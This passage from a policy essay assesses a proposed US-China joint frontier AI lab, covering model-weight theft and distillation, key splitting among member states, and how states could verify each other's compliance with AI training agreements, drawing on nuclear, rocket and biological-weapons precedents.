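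The commentary treats AI's value as continuous, so it recommends standards bodies and agreements for particular uses, like those that govern aviation and telecommunications. These suit a technology that most states will have anyway. They would do little about a general model that can attack computer networks, because its abilities are not confined to one industry. The commentary also predates the strongest evidence of AI's cyber capabilities by more than a year.

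Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating technologies in the dead zone by setting rules for how states behave instead of what they own. Two countries could agree not to use AI to attack each other's hospitals or nuclear command systems without inspecting any models. The victim would learn of a violation only after the damage was done, and might struggle to prove who was responsible. States may accept that risk for attacks they can recover from, but are less likely to accept it for an attack that could remove their ability to retaliate, which is the danger Goldstein and Salib's lab is meant to prevent.

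## Software that can be copied and stolen

Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to share a frontier model partly because copying it costs almost nothing. Easy copying also helps thieves, who can take a model without depriving the owner of it, perhaps without the owner noticing. A joint lab would have to keep its models away from outsiders while giving several governments a stake in them.

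### What needs protection in each field

| Field | What needs protection | Cost of copying | What a thief still needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Bomb designs | Almost nothing | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Impossible to copy | A working design |
| Rockets | Drawings | Almost nothing | Factories and experienced engineers |
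| Biology | Gene sequences | Almost nothing | Synthetic DNA and laboratory skill |
| Biology | Pathogen samples | Low, because they grow | Laboratory skill |
| Frontier AI | Model weights | Almost nothing | Chips and electricity |
| Frontier AI | Training methods | Almost nothing | Chips, data and a new training run |

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a second bomb requires another 8 kilograms. Governments can also recover nuclear material, as the United States did in 1994 when it flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Nobody can recover a published model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards.

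Building rockets depends heavily on know-how. The Soviet Union captured German V-2 parts and engineers in 1945 but did not fly its own copy until 1948.

The contrast with biology is much weaker. A gene sequence is a text file, and in 2002 American researchers announced that they had built live poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA. A laboratory can also grow a large stock of a pathogen from one vial. Lack of skill is still a barrier in biology, as the trial with novices showed, whereas anyone with the right chips can run a model's weights using standard software.

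Smallpox is a useful precedent. Since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the live virus, and the World Health Organization inspects both. Limiting the virus to two sites makes it easier to guard, but in 2014 staff found forgotten vials in a storeroom near Washington, and the virus's genome sequence has been public since the 1990s. Governments achieved this degree of control through national custody and outside inspection, without a joint laboratory. AI would be harder to control because, unlike smallpox, it has commercial uses.

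### Why stolen weights still need chips

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running it takes a cluster of specialised chips, but how much that hinders a thief depends on the intended use. AISI put the cost of one long simulated network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal group could easily pay that. A state that wanted AI to do much of its scientific research would need to run a vast number of copies at once. That would require large data centres, which other states have some chance of tracking.

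The barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

A large advantage in chips does not guarantee a long lead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The comparison is loose, because American companies divide those chips among themselves and use many of them to serve customers. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a joint lab would pull far ahead simply by pooling compute.

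### How far behind open-weight models are

Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so the gap between closed and open-weight models indicates how soon a capability becomes available to everyone. Epoch AI estimated that this gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

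That test is generous, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in just 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference was 8 index points, or nearly seven months of progress at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. Epoch says the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones.

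Government testers found similar gaps. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 months on short cyber tasks and by almost 7 months on simulated networks. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
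| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall capability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Best Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

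These averages may not hold for every jump in capability. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large cyber gains of April 2026 as quickly. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and CAISI tested it on writing attacks that exploit flaws in Chrome.

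Suppose a joint lab builds a model it considers too dangerous to release. If the recent pattern holds, anyone will be able to download a similar model about half a year later, even if the lab's security is perfect. That lead is still useful. Forethought thinks a pause of even a few months could matter enormously during an intelligence explosion, and AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. But a lab that wanted years to work on safety would have to stop other developers from training and publishing models, which would require an exclusive lab or a treaty with the same effect.

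### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. According to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the aim is to capture a model's reasoning as well as its outputs.

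The accusation comes from a government competing with China, and it does not show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. If distillation contributed a lot, a joint lab could lengthen its lead by restricting who can use its models. But because distillation could happen through any user's access, such restrictions would conflict with the promise to share the benefits widely.

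### What Soviet spies obtained from Los Alamos

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, draws lessons from the Manhattan Project for AI and other transformative technologies. According to Hatz, Ord documents how Soviet spying undermined the project's security. Ord infers that an AI project with security as strict as that of Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas, so rival teams would stay close behind. He argues against postponing safety research until powerful AI is almost ready, because a developer with rivals close behind would then have very little time to do it.

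The spies passed on the design of the plutonium implosion bomb and information about enriching uranium. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) cites an estimate by the historian Richard Rhodes that this information sped up the Soviet project by about two years. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one, so by this estimate spying cut the American lead by about a third, from about six years to four. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also says that spying probably helped, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it.

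Much of the remaining delay came from the need for physical materials. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by the middle of 1945, but it still had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce the plutonium. Someone who steals an AI lab's training methods similarly still has to carry out a training run, but someone who steals the weights has the finished product and may already own enough chips to run it. Ord's inference about ideas is therefore, if anything, too optimistic when applied to weights.

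Los Alamos is only one case, however, and some of its weaknesses were avoidable. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes the weaknesses to counterintelligence work that was split among several agencies and a wartime need for talent that left little room to be selective. It also says the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* observes that they kept the project secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. An AI lab could easily repeat that mistake, because it is simpler to keep information from a parliament than from a foreign intelligence service.

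### Whether a joint lab would leak more

Klaus Fuchs, the most important of the spies, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, and the Americans had relied on British security checks. His case illustrates the main worry about a joint lab, that each member has to trust the other members' vetting. But Theodore Hall, who also passed on the implosion design, was an American, so a purely national lab would have leaked as well.

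Adding people matters whatever their nationality. Suppose that *n* people have access to a lab's main secrets, and that each has a probability *p* of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In an invented example where each person with access has a one in a thousand chance of causing a leak in a year, a lab with 500 such people has a 39 per cent chance of a leak that year, and one with 2,000 has an 86 per cent chance. A joint lab that gives many more people access would therefore be less secure than any one company. But five companies with 500 such people each have a 92 per cent chance of at least one leak among them, and a thief who needs only one good model could steal it from any of them. Merging developers therefore improves security only if fewer people end up with access and the old companies stop their own frontier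 work. If they continue that work, the joint lab becomes an additional target.

A single site is also easier to guard than five, though a successful thief would get the combined secrets of all the developers that had joined. Membership can reduce the motive for theft, because a state that is sure of access to the best model has little reason to steal it or pay for its own. This argument is weaker for the most likely thieves. China would keep its motive to steal if it stayed outside a US-led lab, and its own citizens would be working inside the lab if it joined.

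*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that private companies may be unable to protect model weights from determined states without government help. Governments could provide that help, and require companies to meet strict security standards, without foreign partners. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) favours an international project, which it predicts would be more secure than private companies but possibly harder to secure than a US-only project. On security grounds alone, then, the case is for more government involvement and fewer developers, and a national programme could provide both.

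### Dividing the weights among states

That Forethought note, by the philosopher William MacAskill, contains the most specific proposal for protecting weights in a multinational lab. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt its weights and give each founding state a part, and two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine MacAskill suggests) would have to agree to unlock them. This is mainly a safeguard against the United States seizing full control of the data centres once the project had built AGI.

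A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the note, gives Shamir's secret sharing as an example of a suitable method. The simplest case needs two people. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person knows one other point on the line. Two points fix the line, but a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one person alone learns nothing. To require six states, the project would use a curve with more bends:

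f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here *s* is the secret, the *a* values are random, and each state receives one point on the curve. Six points determine *s*, while five leave every value of *s* equally possible. In practice the project would probably encrypt the weights with a short key and divide only the key.

Splitting the key changes how the number of members affects security. Any one member can leak an idea, but a spy would have to steal at least six of the nine parts to get the key. If the spy had an independent one-in-five chance of stealing each part, the chance of getting enough of them would be about 0.3 per cent.

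Dividing a key is an established technique. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, uses it to protect the backup of a master key for the internet's naming system. Five of seven people in different countries would have to help recover that key. Protecting a frontier model in daily use is much harder, and Forethought cites no demonstration at that scale. Chips normally have to decrypt weights to compute with them, and a large model runs on many chips at once. Whoever controls the building might copy the weights while they are decrypted. Specialised hardware can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but the members would then have to trust the hardware, most of which American companies design.

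The two-thirds rule also creates political difficulties. Any four founders could refuse to unlock the model, even when the others needed it urgently. Six could unlock it without the United States, which would probably object. The project could give the United States extra points on the curve, but with each one the United States would need to persuade fewer partners.

Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the training methods. Forethought's project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development, so their staff would know those methods. The United States would host half of the lab's data centres and could break the agreement and train a replacement model. If the weights were divided, this would take at least the length of a training run, which would give the partners some time to respond.

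## What one state can verify about another's AI work

If a member of a joint lab secretly trained a replacement model, its partners could respond only if they found out in time. A treaty without a lab would also depend on detection. States have decades of experience checking one another's reactors and missiles. Some of that experience applies to AI, because frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, but it is much harder for outsiders to learn what those chips have been computing.

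### Declared and undeclared work

To verify that a state is keeping an agreement, inspectors have to confirm that its declared activities are what it says they are and look for activities it hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), divides each of these tasks in two for AI. For declared work, inspectors confirm that a model came from the training run the state describes, and then that the model, data and code meet the agreed rules. For undeclared work, they account for everything that known AI data centres are doing, and then try to establish that there are no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

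The search for undeclared work is harder because a state can demonstrate a capability it has, but has no equally simple way to prove that it lacks one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes how inspectors deal with this. They start by checking the specific claims in a state's declarations, and use other information to look for omissions. They also count an input that every forbidden project would need. If a country has a known stock of chips and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of their use, a secret project can use at most the remaining 5 per cent. The method fails if the country also has chips that inspectors don't know about.

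Iraq shows that governments can miss a real weapons programme or believe in one that has been suspended. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), nuclear inspections in the 1980s concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in spite of them. Governments then greatly strengthened the inspection system. By 2002, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was known to be good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not reassure anyone.

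### Inspections that reveal too much

Iraq could have cleared itself by opening up completely. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein refused because he believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. In general, an inspection open enough to detect cheating may also expose secrets that weaken the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and think it is the main reason arms control is rare.

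In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. An attempt to arm succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and if it does not succeed, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, an agreement can deter secret arming only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is how much more the cheating state would get by succeeding than by being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the benefit a cheater can expect to lose, because the other state withdraws its cooperation once it detects the attempt or sees the finished weapon. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

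If, for illustration, λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, the watching state has to detect at least a third of attempts. If the prize, *G*, doubles to 100, the state has to detect at least 89 per cent. An AI system expected to bring lasting military dominance would therefore need very close monitoring.

Closer monitoring also gives the monitoring state more information it could use in a war. Beyond some level of openness, that state would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if cheating can be detected with less openness than that. For some technologies it cannot, so no inspection regime will satisfy both sides.

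If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, two states could reach an agreement however high the stakes, because they could keep tightening the inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. High stakes therefore do not by themselves rule out an agreement on AI. A lot depends on whether inspectors can check a data centre without learning its other secrets, which is why much of the recent research on AI verification concerns privacy.

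Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in cases that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have exposed its weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Punishment is automatic in the model, but real governments may hesitate to act on ambiguous evidence, so the model's required detection rates are probably too low.

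### Uranium, rocket launches and germs

Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and IAEA inspectors measure it, check the layout of plants, and install cameras and seals. They aim to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of material (8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235) before the state could turn it into a weapon. The target for detection is about a month for material that is nearly ready to use, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

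Accounting alone is not precise enough at the largest plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The cameras and seals help to make up for this. To find undeclared plants, the IAEA relies on tips from national intelligence agencies and its own analysis, then investigates suspicious sites. Baker reports that the strongest version of this system has no known major failures, though only a few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under it.

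Space launches are easier to monitor. A large rocket produces so much heat that infrared satellites detect it within moments, and Baker notes that the superpowers also tracked each other's missile tests by radar. States could verify a limit on the number of launches without inspectors, but a limit on what satellites may do in orbit would be harder to verify because it is difficult to tell civilian from military use.

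Verification is weakest in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspection regime. Inspections would have exposed biotechnology trade secrets, and Harack and colleagues add that the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them as long as they had nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the size of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. It had stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen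 years because its laboratories looked much like civilian ones and nobody had the right to inspect them.

Training a frontier model from scratch is like enriching uranium because it takes months, consumes a scarce physical input and happens at large sites. Modifying a finished model, or using it for a forbidden purpose, is more like working with a pathogen, because it can be quick and small-scale and looks like ordinary activity. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar difference within nuclear technology. Checking a ban on producing bomb material involves a few large, slow plants, while checking a ban on turning that material into weapons could require searching many military bases.

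The comparison suggests that an agreement should concentrate on training. Inspectors could probably achieve less with a dangerous model that already exists, because it would be closer to the biological case from the start.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Harack and colleagues point out that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of those chips. Governments could record each chip as it leaves the factory and require its owners to report sales and transfers.

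A chip register would still have gaps. Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to a report that Harack and colleagues cite, and no register can recover the full history of chips already sold. A 1 per cent error in a count of a million chips is 10,000 chips, enough for a serious training run. The best consumer graphics chips are also nearly as capable as specialised ones, so an agreement would have to include them or limit their use for AI. A country that built its own factories outside the register would be a bigger problem, though an advanced chip industry is expensive and hard to hide.

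Satellite images show large data centres, along with their cooling equipment and power lines. Other intelligence can give a rough idea of the hardware inside. But general-purpose chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather, and satellite images don't show which they are doing. Harack and colleagues conclude that one state cannot verify another's compliance with rules on AI training without that state's cooperation.

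Inspectors would get into a data centre more easily than into a missile base. A visitor sees the building, the hardware and the cables, which are mostly what an inspector needs to check, and learns almost nothing about the models running there. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much more sensitive visits under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Disclosing a data centre's location is more difficult, because an army that depends on AI may not want a rival to know where its chips are. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from military sites so that inspections remain possible.

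### Checking a training run without seeing it

Even after inspectors locate the chips, they need to know what computations the chips ran. The usual proposal relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from a file. The string reveals nothing useful about the file, but any change to the file produces a different string.

The inspected state would run its training as normal while trusted hardware produced commitments, which are strings computed from the code, data and weights. Later it would bring the files to a neutral data centre that both states had built and guarded together. Computers there would recompute the strings from the files. If the two sets matched, both states would know that these were the original files. The inspecting state's tests would then run on them, and only the results would leave the building.

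The arrangement has to protect the inspecting state too. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that knew the questions in advance could prepare its model to pass.

Some of this verification already works. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on one another's private data. Demonstrations of this kind use confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that protects data from outsiders while a program uses it and can confirm which program ran. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for checking commercial models, but that it isn't safe to assume it would protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

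Test results also need interpretation, because a model that fails to help with a weapon during a test may still be able to do so if given better prompts or more time. A model that does help has shown a dangerous capability. Baker and colleagues add that even perfect proof that a model stayed below a set limit on computing operations or test scores would not show that the limit had made anyone safer.

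### Which methods exist

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways, which they call layers, to check on large-scale AI work. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, and together they would cover one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Some features are on sale, but none is secure enough against a hostile state |
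| Network taps | Devices outside the chips record the data passing between them | Needs new devices and ways to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that declared work accounts for all the computing done | Needs better models of how much power a given job should use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Ready, with unclear effectiveness |
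| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence without permission | In use, but hard for other states to check |

Inspectors would use power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre had done and compare that estimate with the work its owner declared. They would then repeat parts of the declared work on a separate trusted computer to check the declaration. A large amount of computing that the declared work did not account for would suggest an undeclared job.

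The methods that rely on people need no new technology, but they are least reliable when the stakes are high. Harack and colleagues expect that a state with something to hide would choose loyal staff and keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen a violation. Pasechnik's defection is evidence that such people do sometimes talk, though it took more than a decade. If intelligence agencies publish proof of a violation, they may also reveal how they obtained it.

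Each technical method has a different obstacle. New security features would have to go into the world's most complex chips, whose designs are closely guarded. Nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China and the United States would each have to trust the other's designs. Network taps avoid some of these problems because they can use simpler chips, which two rivals could manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but they acknowledge many open questions about cost and difficulty.

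Using several layers of verification makes detection much more likely if the layers are independent. Six layers that each had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation would together have an 88 per cent chance. If a state's control over its staff defeated both whistleblowing and interviews, the remaining four would have a 76 per cent chance. If the technical methods were also not ready yet, only intelligence would remain, with a 30 per cent chance.

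Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic, but warn that a state could probably get around their technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Brundage, who advocates a joint lab, is an author of both reports, so their agreement is not fully independent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists expert attempts to defeat a proposed system as work still to be done. The five-year estimate is therefore a judgement about engineering work that has hardly started.

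### Whether nuclear methods carry over

In 2023 Baker argued that preparation could reduce the problems of AI verification to a level states had already managed in nuclear arms control. He considered only training models on thousands of specialised chips. On secrecy, he noted that almost every state has disclosed the locations of its nuclear power plants, and the superpowers disclosed their nuclear weapon bases. He roughly calculated that AI inspections would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear ones.

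Baker's conclusion holds only if researchers develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing what is on them, and governments set up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly in a crisis. The strongest nuclear inspection systems also started small and expanded. Inspectors started with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear plants, and the superpowers tried out inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones.

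In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that AI would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open-source models spread, because it is software with uses throughout society. Nuclear weapons require special materials with measurable signatures, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. Afina and Lewis suggest looking instead to drug regulation, where a product reaches the market in stages after audits and risk assessments, and to the UN's climate panel as a model for an international body.

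Baker disagrees with Afina and Lewis less than their conclusions suggest, because he is writing about how developers make frontier models and they are writing mostly about models in use. Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers, and Baker would inspect those supercomputers. But his method would do nothing about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and for such models Afina and Lewis's objection is decisive.

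Their point about traces also exposes a weakness in Baker's comparison. Uranium particles can remain in a building for years, so an inspector who arrives late may still find evidence. A chip used in a training run looks the same afterwards as one that wasn't. Unless trusted devices had recorded the run, the inspector would have to rely on paperwork, witnesses or a copy of the model, so AI inspections would need to be continuous.

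The Oxford report notes that earlier work, including Vaynman and Volpe's pessimistic forecast for AI, did not consider inspections by software that protects the inspected state's secrets. This gives some reason for optimism, because such inspections would address the trade-off that has blocked so many agreements. Nuclear inspectors had no equivalent for most of the Cold War, so if the technology works, AI could become easier to inspect than nuclear weapons in this one respect. Baker's claim is plausible for large training runs if someone makes the preparations, but he doubts that states will accept much of a burden while AI security remains a low priority.

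### A compute threshold that stands still

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on training compute, which inspectors can measure, as a stand-in for a better rule. Under the better rule, an international body would approve developers' evidence that a system is safe. According to the paper, researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say how that rule would work.

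A fixed limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve, and a simple formula shows how quickly. If a capability needs *C* FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it needs

C / gᵗ.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because a dangerous capability requires that much compute today. In two years, the same capability will need a ninth as much if efficiency improves threefold each year, or a thirty-sixth if it improves sixfold.

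The last two columns of the table convert these figures into something inspectors might look for. Both are calculated for a hypothetical 90-day training run on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draw 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. These speed and power figures are roughly right for good chips from a few years ago.

| When | Compute needed | Chips for 90 days | Power |
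| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 | 48 megawatts |
| In two years, at 3 times a year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| In two years, at 6 times a year | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 900 | 1.3 megawatts |

A site that draws 48 megawatts is a substantial industrial facility, but one that draws 1.3 megawatts could be an ordinary business and would be unlikely to stand out in satellite images. The RAND methods are meant for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so at the faster rate the capability would fall outside their scope within two years. Newer chips would reduce the numbers further.

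Lowering the limit each year would keep the dangerous capability covered by the rules, but inspectors would have to cover many more sites and more harmless projects would need permission. Inspectors would also have to know how fast efficiency was improving. The best algorithms are trade secrets, so a state might not know that its rival had found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute. Shavit's proposals, which Baker draws on, would give inspectors better information about declared runs, but not about an algorithm that a rival had not yet used in one.

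The calculation follows one fixed capability, but the models that most worry governments may be well beyond today's and need far more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could keep those models out of reach for a time even as older capabilities spread. A compute limit is therefore best seen as a way to delay a capability. If founding a joint lab took five years, a limit written into the first draft of its treaty would be out of date before the treaty came into force, because at the slower rate the original capability would by then need less than a two-hundredth of the compute.

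### What an exclusive lab would still have to prove

An exclusive lab's own work is easier to verify than the absence of frontier projects elsewhere, because there is only one such lab and everyone can see what it is doing. But its members also need proof that nobody is training a frontier model outside it. Inspectors would still have to search the same data centres, looking for any frontier project rather than only unsafe ones.

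The Oxford report rates agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, because international institutions normally give their members enough information to see how shared resources are used. It also says that a single project for the most dangerous AI would need a ban on such work elsewhere, backed by broad regulation of AI development. It rates that regulation as unverifiable today. An exclusive lab needs both a pooling agreement and a ban, so it cannot be more verifiable than the ban.

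One advantage of a complete ban over safety rules is that inspectors would need to see less of an outside project's contents. They would only have to judge whether it was a frontier training run, not whether it was safe. But the data centres that serve existing models to customers would stay open, and many of their chips could also train new models, so inspectors would still have to establish what those chips were doing.

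The ban would also need more reliable verification than a looser limit would. Coe and Vaynman observe that holding a state to zero nuclear weapons takes closer monitoring than holding it to a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. A secret frontier model would likewise be worth more if there were one official lab instead of ten competing companies, so states would have more reason to cheat the better the exclusive lab worked.

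Detection would also have to be fast. In the example above, a forbidden training run would take 90 days, so an annual inspection could easily come too late to stop it, and nobody can recall weights that a state has already copied.

Goldstein and Salib's plan requires the United States and China to be able to detect a secret rival to the joint lab. Their confidence that this is possible is reasonable for a large rival but premature for a small one. If the rival started from nothing and needed tens of thousands of chips, the two countries' intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of noticing the purchases, the construction or the power supply, though they would still have to work out what the site was for. If a member instead made modest improvements to its own copy of the lab's model, it could do so without changing anything outside the building. Detecting that would require monitoring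 devices that are still under development.

A non-exclusive lab avoids this problem because it doesn't forbid work elsewhere. Its members could start work without waiting for a new inspection system. But companies and other states would keep training their own models, and the lab would have no more freedom to slow down than they do. Advocates whose main concern is the race therefore need an exclusive lab, which requires proving that others have stopped.

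### Whether shared staff and facilities would help

Advocates can reply that a joint lab would itself be a form of verification. Scientists from rival states who worked side by side would know what the project was training and would notice if it changed direction. Harack and colleagues also suggest that pooling resources makes states less threatening to one another and makes their remaining resources easier to check. If the members moved 80 per cent of their AI chips into the lab, inspectors would have only the other 20 per cent to monitor elsewhere.

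A joint lab would make declared work easier to verify, because members would not need commitments and neutral data centres to learn about a model their own staff had helped train. It would also partly solve the problem of the moving threshold. A lab at the frontier would know how much compute a capability currently required and could tell inspectors when to lower the limit. The Acheson-Lilienthal board had a similar reason for wanting its atomic authority to do research.

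The advantage is weaker outside the lab. Moving most of the chips into it would mean taking them from the companies that now use them to serve customers, which few governments would do. States that had not joined would remain as hard to inspect as before. The lab's staff would also take home what they learned. A member that understood the best training methods could attempt a secret project with fewer chips and a better chance of success, which would raise λ in Coe and Vaynman's model and therefore the amount of monitoring needed.

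The researchers a government sends to a joint lab would also be poor evidence that it was doing no AI work elsewhere. It could send some of its best people and keep others at home, and their colleagues at the lab might not know. In a small field, the absence of well-known scientists would be a useful clue, but it would become less useful as AI does more of the research.

An inspectorate with its own researchers could provide some of the benefits of a joint lab, although it would probably lag behind the companies. A joint lab has the clearest advantage when states want to continuously monitor one project that they all depend on. Even with a joint lab, states would need chip records, monitoring devices and access to data centres to be confident that no other project exists. They can start putting these in place before they agree on whether to share a lab.

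## Private ownership and cost

A joint lab needs chips, staff and know-how that companies now hold, while inspectors can check a data centre without owning it. The US government had no such owners to negotiate with when it started the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Companies still did much of the work. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government was the only buyer, whereas frontier AI developers have many customers. By September 2026 Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

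### What the companies spend

After the first-quarter results of 2026, the Taiwanese financial journalist 劉 reported in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned $725 billion of capital spending for the year. The total has changed little since, because Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans while Microsoft cut its own. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) totals the October forecasts at $720 billion to $740 billion, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

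| Spending | Rough amount in 2026 dollars | Period | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four US technology firms | $720–740 billion | 2026 | All capital spending, on AI and everything else |
| CERN | $1.5 billion | Each year | Member states' contributions to running the laboratory and its accelerators |
| Manhattan Project | $35 billion | Whole project | Factories, laboratories, materials and staff |
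| Apollo | $250 billion | Whole programme | Rockets, spacecraft, ground facilities and flights |
| Human Genome Project | $6.5 billion | Whole project | US public money only, for sequencing and related research |

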